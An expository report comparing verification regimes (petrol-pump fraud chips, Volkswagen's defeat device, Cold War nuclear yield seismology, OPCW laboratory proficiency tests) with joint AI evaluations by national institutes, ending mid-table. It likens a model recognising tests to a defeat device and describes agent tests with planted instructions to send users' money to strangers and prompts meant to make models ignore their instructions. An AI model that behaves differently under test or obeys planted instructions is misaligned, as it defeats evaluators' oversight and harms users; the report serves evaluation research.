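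Another weakness of the identifiers is that the instrument itself reports them, so a fraudster who replaces the whole program can make the new one display the old version number or checksum. Hardware seals, digital signatures and code inspections make this harder, but they don't remove the need to measure the fuel. Delak (2026) reports in *International Legal Metrology Update* that D 31 is under revision. D 31 deals with AI inside measuring instruments, not with tests of what AI models can do. Separately, the OIML has joined a consortium on quality infrastructure for AI.

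### Instruments that passed the test and cheated afterwards

In 1998 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four men over computer chips in petrol pumps that, they alleged, overstated how much fuel customers had received. The inspectors' measuring cans were accurate enough, but the chips were hard to catch because the fraudsters knew that inspectors usually pumped five or ten gallons, and the chips gave the right amount at those volumes. Suspicion grew when motorists complained that they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold.

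A later fraud in India worked at any volume. In April 2017, police in the state of Uttar Pradesh raided petrol stations in Lucknow and found chips that staff could switch on and off by remote control, so they could turn them off when an inspector arrived. According to the police, customers received about 5 to 10% less fuel than they paid for. A 5% shortfall is ten times the error that R 117 allows. A chip that adds false pulses between the sensor and the computer would also leave the approved software untouched, so the software's checksum would still match the certificate. The police found the chips by opening the dispensers, which they had the legal power to do.

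Volkswagen exploited the same weakness on a much larger scale with its diesel cars, which lie outside the OIML's field. American regulators approved cars based on a laboratory test in which the driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. The engine software detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls properly during the test and cut them back on the road. American law already banned such software as a "defeat device".

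Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group that had expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones. They put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens had met the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the rollers, but the researchers' 2014 report found that on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

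The road tests showed that something was wrong but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, which helped little. California's regulator then put the cars back on the rollers and repeated one part of the standard test many times. Emissions rose as the run went on, which should not have happened if the system was working properly. Regulators made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's diesels for the next year without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had used a defeat device. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

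Investigators exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars under conditions the software did not treat as a test. Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have worked, because every car contained the same software and would have passed. More accurate instruments there would not have helped either. For this reason, the EU has required road tests for new types of car since September 2017. An AI evaluator faces a similar problem when a model recognises a test, which it may do without having been programmed to.

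A published test protocol makes results comparable, but it also lets anyone who wants to cheat prepare for the test. Regulators can keep the standard test for comparing products and add others whose details they do not announce. Results from these additional tests are harder to compare between laboratories, but a large gap between them and the standard results is enough to catch a defeat device.

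### Where inspection powers are needed

Much of this system works without any power to enforce it. A country can adopt the error limits and test methods by copying them into its own law. A regulator can accept a foreign test report if it trusts the laboratory, and experts from one country can assess a laboratory in another with its consent. An approved program has the same identifier everywhere, so an inspector in Kenya can check the identifier on a dispenser against a certificate issued in the Netherlands.

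First verification, sealing and re-verification need a law that makes it illegal to use an unchecked instrument. Without one, the petrol stations that cheat most would be the least likely to ask for a check. Surprise inspections also require a legal right to enter the premises and open the machine. The OIML has no inspectors with such rights, and a state would probably not give them to a rival's officials. Its certificates therefore work best between countries that police their own markets, since a country with weak inspection can import well-designed dispensers and still have dishonest petrol stations.

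Volkswagen's case falls between the two. The researchers in West Virginia had no official powers, but they didn't need the company's permission because anyone could buy or rent the cars. Their measurements raised the alarm, but Volkswagen confessed only when regulators threatened to keep its new models off the American market. Outsiders could likewise test a publicly sold AI model in ways its developer had not prepared for. A government with a large market can go further and demand documents or block sales, as the EU now can with general-purpose AI models. Neither approach gives a state much power over a model that a rival has built for its own use and does not sell abroad.

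## Measuring under arms treaties: nuclear test yields and chemical samples

The team in West Virginia could test Volkswagens directly, but American researchers during the Cold War had to record Soviet nuclear explosions with instruments in other countries, because the Soviet Union tested its bombs underground in closed areas. From 1974 the United States had to check these tests against a treaty limit on yield, and it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating.

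President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow that July. It limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon first offered 100, but the defense secretary insisted on 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits. The highest was probably chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme.

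The limit took effect in spring 1976. Both governments said they were observing it, but they did not ratify the treaty until 1990. Under the original protocol, each side would give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area only on ratification, so that the other could calibrate its seismic readings. Some US senators hesitated to support ratification because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, and this delayed the release of data that would have reduced their doubts.

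### How seismologists estimate a yield

An underground explosion sends out pressure waves, called P waves, which travel through the Earth and reach distant stations first. From each station's record, a seismologist takes the largest movement of the ground in the first few seconds, *A*, in nanometres, and the duration of one wave, *T*, in seconds. The magnitude is

$$m_b = \log_{10}(A/T) + C$$

where *C* allows for the distance from the explosion. Waves ten times as large add one unit. The seismologist then averages the results from many stations.

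Turning a magnitude into a yield *Y*, in kilotons, takes a second formula, which seismologists derive from explosions whose yields they already know. The Americans had plenty of these in Nevada. The coefficients that the US government used are secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions there:

$$\log_{10} Y = 1.25\,m_b - 4.95$$

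The largest Soviet tests under the treaty took place at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. For that area, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, found

$$m_b = 4.48 + 0.79\,\log_{10} Y$$

If the Soviet Union explodes a 150-kiloton bomb at Shagan River, the logarithm of the yield is 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.48 + 0.79 × 2.18, or 6.20. An analyst who puts 6.20 into the Nevada formula gets 1.25 × 6.20 − 4.95 = 2.80, which is the logarithm of about 630 kilotons, so a legal test looks more than four times as powerful as it was. In Nevada the same bomb would have had a magnitude of 5.70, because the waves reaching distant stations would have been about a third as large.

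The main cause is that the hot upper mantle under Nevada weakens P waves, while the older, cooler rock under Kazakhstan lets them through. Sykes attributes a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 units to this effect and a little more to the softer rock where the Americans conducted most of their tests. The formula was sound in Nevada, and more seismic stations would not have corrected it for Kazakhstan. An AI evaluator who calibrated a test on their own country's models and then applied it to a rival's could make the same kind of mistake.

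American seismologists had seen the problem before the treaty existed. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an island in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### The correction of 1977 and the accusations

When the limit took effect, the US Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the unit's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the Nevada formula needed a correction for Soviet sites. But the panel wanted to be fairly sure it never underestimated a Soviet test, so it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested.

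Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2 magnitude units and estimate 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. The table shows the results of applying several corrections to the 150-kiloton test, using the published formulas.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 (official value from 1977) | 355 kilotons |
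| 0.35 (estimate from the shape of the signal) | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 173 kilotons |
| 0.50 (difference between the two formulas) | 150 kilotons |

The choice that the panel called conservative reduced the risk of missing a violation but made false accusations more likely. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Some Americans thought even the small correction was too generous. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adjusted the calculations to avoid confronting Moscow, making tests of about 300 kilotons appear legal. The timing did look suspicious, since Carter wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Defense Department studies had documented the difference between the sites in the early 1970s, before the treaty existed.

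Seismologists could also check the correction against Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and are hardly affected by the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions from both P waves and Rayleigh waves. With the uncorrected Nevada formula, P waves gave yields three to four times as large as Rayleigh waves did. The discrepancy alone did not show which figure was wrong, because an explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which distorts the surface waves.

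A third method, based on P-wave delays, helped to decide. Hot rock both weakens and delays P waves, so the delay shows roughly how much they have weakened. For decades the Soviet Union had published the arrival times of earthquake waves at its stations, including one at Semipalatinsk. Seismologists used these times to calculate a correction of 0.45 ± 0.02, and the Rayleigh waves indicated about the same value. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had reached a similar interpretation some years earlier.

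Still, the agreement did not prove that every Soviet test was legal. Even with the larger correction, five tests had estimated yields between about 155 and 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought the local rock or a slightly larger correction might explain the excess, but they accepted that these tests could have been somewhat over the limit. The treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers could not predict a new bomb's yield exactly.

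### What a factor of two meant

Officials also argued about the random scatter in the estimates. The government described its seismic method as accurate within a factor of two, meaning that for a 150-kiloton bomb, 95% of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Metrologists would call this an expanded uncertainty, though one applied by multiplying and dividing rather than adding and subtracting.

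Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. This was roughly right, but it wrongly implied that the Soviet Union could test at 300 without being caught. A 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, and the same chance of registering at 600 or above. A government planning to cheat could not know in advance which way the error would go. If it cheated repeatedly, its results would average well above the limit, which is why the Nixon and Ford administrations had considered the method good enough. A single test at 180 kilotons could have escaped notice, but it would have been much less useful to a weapons designer.

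The uncertainty was also larger than it needed to be. If several methods have independent errors and each is accurate within a factor of two, combining *n* of them gives a factor of

$$F = 2^{1/\sqrt{n}}$$

or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Averaging of this kind cannot remove an error common to all the methods, such as a wrong correction for the site. For that, the Americans needed explosions of known yield in Soviet rock.

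The Americans could not accept the Soviet Union's stated yields for calibration tests without checking them. If Soviet officials had reported a 150-kiloton calibration test as 100 kilotons, the Americans would have underestimated the yield of every later test by about a third.

### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan distrusted seismic estimates and wanted to renegotiate the treaty around an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder at the surface measures electrically how fast the cable shortens. Analysts estimate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock, because a more powerful bomb drives the shock wave outwards faster.

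The US government said that CORRTEX would be accurate within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. Van der Vink and Paine think the government oversold the method. If the technicians misjudge the distance between cable and bomb by one metre, the estimate for a test near the limit can be wrong by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which span of the recording analysts use. For an American explosion of 62 kilotons in granite, one span gave an average of 110 kilotons, while a slightly narrower one gave 60. The analysts knew which span to use because they had earlier tests in similar rock, so CORRTEX too depended on calibration.

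The two governments agreed to try out their methods on one explosion in each country, with a planned yield of 100 to 150 kilotons. Each let the other bring cables and seismic instruments to its test site, where for decades it had not let the other's weapons specialists work. By June 1988 the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*, and Soviet scientists were preparing in Nevada.

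The first explosion, in Nevada that August, embarrassed the Americans. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit of 150. Measurements from distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and they were probably right, since a true yield of 140 is well within CORRTEX's stated uncertainty. But by the same reasoning, Soviet tests with seismic estimates slightly over 150 may also have been legal.

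The second explosion took place at Shagan River on 14 September. Sykes, citing the *New York Times*, gives the American on-site figure as 115 kilotons and the Soviet one as 122. The figures differed by about 6%, although each side had used its own equipment. Both fitted the relationship between magnitude and yield that Sykes and colleagues had worked out from afar. The official results remained secret, so outside scientists had to rely on leaks to the press.

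One explosion could not calibrate the whole Shagan River test area. Sykes found that, for the same yield, P waves from the northeast were 0.145 magnitude units weaker than those from the southwest. With the southwestern formula, a 150-kiloton test in the northeast would appear to be about 98 kilotons. A government that had measured only one explosion, in a place chosen by its rival, could have missed this difference.

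In June 1988 the two governments finally exchanged yields for past tests, five from each side. American officials refused to publish the Soviet figures, although the Soviet government had given permission. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many tests from before 1973. Sykes checked these against a formula based mainly on explosions in other parts of the world, each corrected for the local rock. For two tests in 1972, the Soviet scientists gave yields of 165 and 140 kilotons, and Sykes's best estimates were 154 and 138. The published yields were evidently close to the truth, a conclusion Sykes could reach without taking the Soviet scientists' word for it.

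Sykes then recalculated the yields of the tests at Shagan River since 1976, using both P waves and another kind of wave that travels through the crust. Only five came out above 150 kilotons, and the largest was 170. Each excess was within the uncertainty, so all were consistent with Soviet compliance. Sykes added that the method still could not reliably detect a breach of 10% or less.

### The protocol of 1990

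In February 1990 the US government's annual report on Soviet compliance stopped calling the violations "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested some tests over the limit. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol on 1 June. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the explosion on site with cables and record it at three seismic stations inside the testing country. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the site and its rock. A cable so close to a bomb might pick up electrical signals that reveal something of its design, so the protocol let the testing side fit equipment to block them.

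The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet test.

### Testing the laboratories that look for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and lets its inspectors take samples away for analysis. The chemicals that mustard gas leaves behind have the same molecular structure in Syria as in a reference bottle in Finland, so inspectors don't have to calibrate for the site, as they do with nuclear tests. The weak point is the laboratory, because any laboratory could make a mistake or lie, and many of those that can do the work belong to defence ministries.

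The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore sends samples from its investigations only to laboratories it has designated. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 in 24 states. The United States, Russia, China, India and South Korea have two each, and the other states, including Iran, Pakistan and Britain, have one each.

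A laboratory earns its designation through proficiency tests, which the OPCW holds about twice a year. The organisers add several weapons-related chemicals to solid or liquid samples without telling the participants which ones. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* (Koester, Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests from the point of view of Livermore, which is also a designated laboratory. The concentrations range from 1 to 50 parts per million, and the organisers often mix in diesel fuel or other substances to hide the target chemicals. Participants must confirm each chemical with at least two techniques. According to a 2026 conference presentation by Atas, they have 15 days to analyse six samples and report their results.

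OPCW (2026) published the grades for the 58th test, which ended in March and used seven chemicals:

| Grade | Chemicals identified with sufficient data | Regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | Four or five | 3 |
| D | None or one | 2 |

Both Chinese laboratories, both Russian ones, Iran's, Pakistan's, Britain's and Livermore received an A. Of the 14 designated laboratories that took part as regular participants, 11 received an A and three received a B. Laboratories still seeking designation did worse overall.

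A laboratory gets no credit for naming the right chemical without sufficient data to support it. Hungary's laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data were insufficient for each one. This rule makes the grades more useful to distrustful governments, which would want to check the data behind a finding before accepting it.

The OPCW also divides the work of running the tests among institutions in different countries. South Korea's defence agency prepared the samples for the 58th test, and a Spanish laboratory reviewed the answers. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that a Chinese military laboratory evaluated reports from 22 laboratories, including Livermore's, in an earlier test. A biased evaluator would have trouble hiding the bias, because participants see a preliminary evaluation and have two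 weeks to object.

### The price of a false positive

A laboratory that misses a chemical gets a lower grade, but one that reports a relevant chemical that isn't there fails the test and loses its designation. False positives are penalized more heavily because in a real investigation they could lead governments to accuse an innocent state of a chemical attack. The American panel of 1977 had instead preferred false alarms to missed violations. The OPCW's rule, however, encourages laboratories to leave out a chemical they are unsure of, which helps a guilty state.

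Livermore came close to making such an error in the 54th test, in 2023. Its instruments found an unknown compound, and a standard database identified it as 2-hydroxyethyl vinyl sulfone, with a probability of 85%. The chemists made that substance and ran it through the same instrument, but it behaved differently from the unknown. Further tests showed that the sample contained 1,4-oxathiane 4,4-dioxide, a breakdown product of mustard gas with the same atoms in a different arrangement. The database entry was wrong, so any other laboratory that relied on it could have made the same mistake. The same compound was among the seven in the 58th test.

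To be designated, a laboratory needs accreditation for this kind of analysis and must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. Its three most recent grades must be all As, or two As and a B. To stay on the list, it must normally take a test every calendar year. After a poor result, the OPCW can suspend or remove the laboratory, and in either case stops sending it real samples. A suspended laboratory with two Cs on its record needs several good tests to be reinstated, which takes more than a year.

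Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. The OPCW did not name them, but only four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had grades that fell short of the rule. The Japanese laboratory had an A, then two Cs and a B. Three of the four countries are American allies, while the Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories all kept their status. These results give little support to the claim that the West controls the grading.

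### Splitting samples and guarding them

A good grade shows that a laboratory can do the work, but its staff know when they are being tested, so they could analyse the test samples honestly and still falsify results in a real case. The convention therefore requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. The inspected state can keep a portion of each sample, or take a duplicate, and have its own chemists repeat the analysis.

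A case from Syria shows the value of a second laboratory. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* reports that Dutch and German laboratories used several methods to examine numerous tissues from one victim, and that both found evidence of sarin. The OPCW had no proficiency tests for human tissue at the time. It began holding annual tests in 2016.

Agreement between laboratories is worth little if somebody tampered with the sample before it reached them. Inspectors therefore seal each container and keep a chain of custody, a record of who holds it from collection to analysis. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* lists chain of custody among the skills the proficiency tests cover. The OPCW also does not disclose which laboratories work on a case, which makes it harder for a government to pressure them.

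The OPCW also sends laboratories control samples, whose contents it knows, along with real blood and other biomedical samples. Under the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015), a laboratory loses its designation if it gets a control wrong, colludes with another laboratory or falsifies test results. If the staff cannot tell the controls from the real samples, they cannot choose to be honest only when they are being tested.

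The convention also limits what inspectors may learn, because chemical companies have trade secrets and military bases have secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If one state demands a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, the inspected state may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and restrict the analysis to whether particular chemicals are present. The inspectors' instruments can be set to compare every reading with a library of relevant chemicals and display only the matches. This hides a factory's other products, but it also hides any new weapon missing from the library. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

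### The Salisbury poisoning

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British government chemists at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

Porton Down is a designated laboratory, but it belongs to one side of the dispute, so Britain invited the OPCW to check its result. An OPCW team took its own environmental samples, obtained blood from the victims, and received portions of the British samples for comparison. Designated laboratories analysed the material, and on 12 April the OPCW confirmed the British identification. It reported that the chemical was very pure but did not say who had made or used it.

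Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had also found the incapacitating agent BZ, and a precursor used to make it, in the samples. He added that NATO countries had possessed BZ. The OPCW's director-general replied that the precursor came from a control sample. The organisation's own laboratory had prepared it to check the quality of the analysis, and it had nothing to do with Salisbury.

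The explanation fits the OPCW's normal procedure, and a proficient laboratory should have found the precursor. But the full results were confidential, so the public had to take the director-general's word over Lavrov's. The control sample protected against a dishonest laboratory, but it also gave a hostile government material for a plausible story. The OPCW could have reduced this risk by giving several governments a sealed description of each control sample before the analysis, to be opened if anyone challenged the result.

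### What the measurements left open

The two treaties had to make up for different gaps. American seismologists had good instruments but did not know how Soviet rock affected the waves, and the surest way to find out was to measure an explosion at the Soviet site. Once they had a reliable formula for estimating yield, they could use their own stations and staff and did not have to trust Soviet reports. But each side had to make a large concession by letting foreign specialists drill beside one of its bombs. Testing a chemical laboratory is much easier, since the organisers only have to send it some samples, and it reveals no military secrets. But the test must be repeated for as long as anyone relies on the laboratory, because staff and equipment change.

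Both methods also require access to the site. CORRTEX could not detect a secret nuclear test because technicians had to prepare the hole in advance, and even a perfect laboratory cannot find a chemical stockpile that no inspector has visited.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that measurement was never the main obstacle in the nuclear case. They say the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing weapons and used doubts about verification to delay a complete ban. Both had a stake in the issue, since one worked for a consortium of seismologists and the other for an environmental group that had funded American seismic work near Semipalatinsk. But they quote a senior Pentagon official who described a similar strategy after leaving office in 1988. The Cold War was also ending as the new data came in, so it is hard to tell how much the better measurements contributed to the Senate's unanimous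 vote.

In the Salisbury case, the laboratories could identify the molecule but not who had left it there. Britain's case against Russia depended on police work and intelligence, which no proficiency test covers. Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain in early April, but the OPCW's executive council voted it down. That June, member states voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against, and has rejected the findings of the team the OPCW set up for this purpose.

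## The joint tests of AI models by national institutes since 2024

Before a laboratory could analyze the Salisbury samples, it had to show the OPCW that it could identify undisclosed chemicals in a test sample prepared by others. Nobody sets such tests for the government institutes that evaluate AI models. The closest equivalent is a series of joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models and discuss why their results differ.

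The institutes belong to the Network, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network took its present name, which omits "safety", when it met in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

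France and Germany both joined the Metre Convention four years after a war between them. The Network's members, by contrast, are mostly allies, and the American government has said it participates partly to "counter authoritarian influence" (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026)). The exercises can therefore show how far honest institutes disagree, but they provide little evidence of how well the methods would work if one participant wanted to deceive the others.

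### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to compare their methods and needed only a model that all of them could use. It therefore mattered little that the benchmarks were already easy for the model, or that it is now long out of date.

One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school arithmetic problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), Singapore measured the model's score at 89.9%, about five points below Britain's result and more than six below America's. Singapore and the United States had used the same eight examples, so the examples could not explain the gap between their scores.

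The institutes exchanged code and records and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how the software extracted the final result from the text. For example, if an answer reaches the limit before the final number appears, the software marks it wrong even if the arithmetic was correct. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

In the second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, the model answers questions about short passages. Some questions can't be answered from the passage, so the benchmark also tests how often the model makes up an answer. The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. For this benchmark, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompts mattered, and the American institute spent the most time improving its own.

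| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

Under the rules of a key comparison, the organisers would have excluded both of Singapore's results, because Singapore stated no uncertainty. They also would not have told Singapore how far its first score was from the others.

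Joint debugging finds faults faster, and the Network was open about the original score. But the institutes looked for errors in that score because it disagreed with the other two, so the corrected score is weaker evidence that the other two were right. If all three had shared a fault, their scores would have agreed and the institutes would have had no reason to look for it.

### What the stated uncertainties covered

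Metrologists would compare the British and American results using the agreement ratio, which is above 1 when two results disagree. The Network did not say whether the figures after the ± were standard uncertainties or expanded uncertainties with 95% coverage. The ratio is about 1.0 for GSM8K and 9.4 for SQuAD 2.0 if they were standard uncertainties, and about 2.0 and 19 if they were expanded.

They were almost certainly standard uncertainties. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If a model answers 96.4% of them correctly, the luck of the draw in choosing the questions gives a standard uncertainty of

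$$\sqrt{\frac{0.964 \times 0.036}{1319}} \approx 0.5\%$$

and the same calculation for the British score gives 0.6%. Both match the published figures. The GSM8K scores were therefore on the edge of disagreement even after the debugging, while the SQuAD 2.0 scores were far apart.

That calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, which is wrong if two institutes use the same questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) addresses this by distinguishing "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

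Suppose a model always solves 62 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 38. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 62%, because another run would give the same score. Its generalized accuracy has a standard uncertainty of 4.9 points, because a different 100 tasks might have been harder. Real models are also inconsistent, solving a task on one attempt and failing it on the next. If there are *n* tasks with *k* attempts at each, the two uncertainties are roughly

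$$u_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}}, \qquad u_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}}$$

where *σ*<sub>w</sub> is the scatter between attempts at the same task and *σ*<sub>b</sub> is the variation in difficulty between tasks. More attempts reduce the part that comes from inconsistency, but only more tasks reduce the rest.

NIST tried its methods on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, using statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty. A set of AI models had almost the same average score, about 83%, on two groups of questions. The averages don't show that the models answered any one question more consistently in the group about reading tables, or that results varied less from question to question in the group about logical arguments.

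The institutes in the pilot apparently used the same questions, so they should have compared benchmark accuracy, which has the smaller uncertainty. The published ± figures were too large for comparing the institutes' results, so the ratios above are too low. But the figures left out the effect of the choice of protocol, which was far larger on SQuAD 2.0. The three institutes' scores there have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the stated uncertainties. Three scores allow only a rough estimate, but the prompt would clearly have been the largest component of any complete uncertainty budget.

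### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

The American institute also ran the pilot's third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, so the test may have underestimated the model's ability in other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to design such tests.

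The next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in its members' other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including French, Japanese and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, piracy or finding private information, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

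Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had a third model grade the answers. Members then graded by hand the answers in their own languages. They judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Both models generally did slightly better in English.

The human and automated graders disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader thought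 it encouraged the user.

When human and automated graders disagreed, the organisers sensibly used the human grade, but the human graders were not a reliable reference. Most languages had only a few graders, and some graders changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Because institutes graded different languages, a strict grader in one country could make the safeguards look worse in that language than in others. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the differences between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

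In some cases the right grade depended on the country. The Canadian institute graded the Cantonese answers, including one to a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The prompt was meant to test whether the model would help someone infringe copyright, but the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. Unlike the length of a gauge block, the acceptability of an answer about copyright can differ between Ottawa and London. The institutes would have had to specify a legal system as part of the measurand.

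This exercise compared graders more than it compared laboratories. Australia and Japan repeated Singapore's runs in Mandarin and Japanese, with slightly different computing setups. But the main results for each language came from a single run by Singapore, because three trial runs in English and two in Japanese had seemed consistent enough.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain tested Mistral Large on the 40 hacking tasks of a public benchmark, Cybench, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Drawing on the pilot, members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the same software, Inspect, to read the records, which saved them a good deal of time. But only Britain ran the tests, so its scores could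 not be compared with another institute's.

### The exercise on agents

The largest joint exercise so far tested AI agents. The Network published the results in July 2025 at its Vancouver meeting (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Every member except the United States took part, although the cybersecurity tests used an American version of Cybench.

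In the part that Singapore led, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents had simulated tools for jobs such as sending emails or transferring money. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it behaved safely. One model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across the languages, and the other's from about 14% to 35%.

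With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a standard uncertainty of about four points from the choice of tasks alone, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The automated graders could not resolve these differences either, because one disagreed with the human graders in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. From the same human grades, the Canadian chapter of the report gives one model's English pass rate as 57.1% and the French chapter as 60%, perhaps because the institutes treated unclassifiable results differently.

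Low ability could also be mistaken for safety. When given harmless tasks in Farsi, one of the models followed planted instructions less often than in English. The Canadian institute found that the agents' tools failed much more often in Farsi and suspected that the agents were worse at carrying out the planted instructions. If so, a more capable model would do more harm in Farsi, and its pass rate would fall.

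### What moved the cybersecurity scores

Britain led the cybersecurity part, and the EU's AI Office and Australia also ran tests. They tested two open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on Cybench and Intercode, an easier benchmark with 79 tasks. The institutes started from a common protocol of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The agents could use two programming tools, bash and Python. The institutes then changed one setting at a time, keeping the others constant.

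| What changed | Values tested | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
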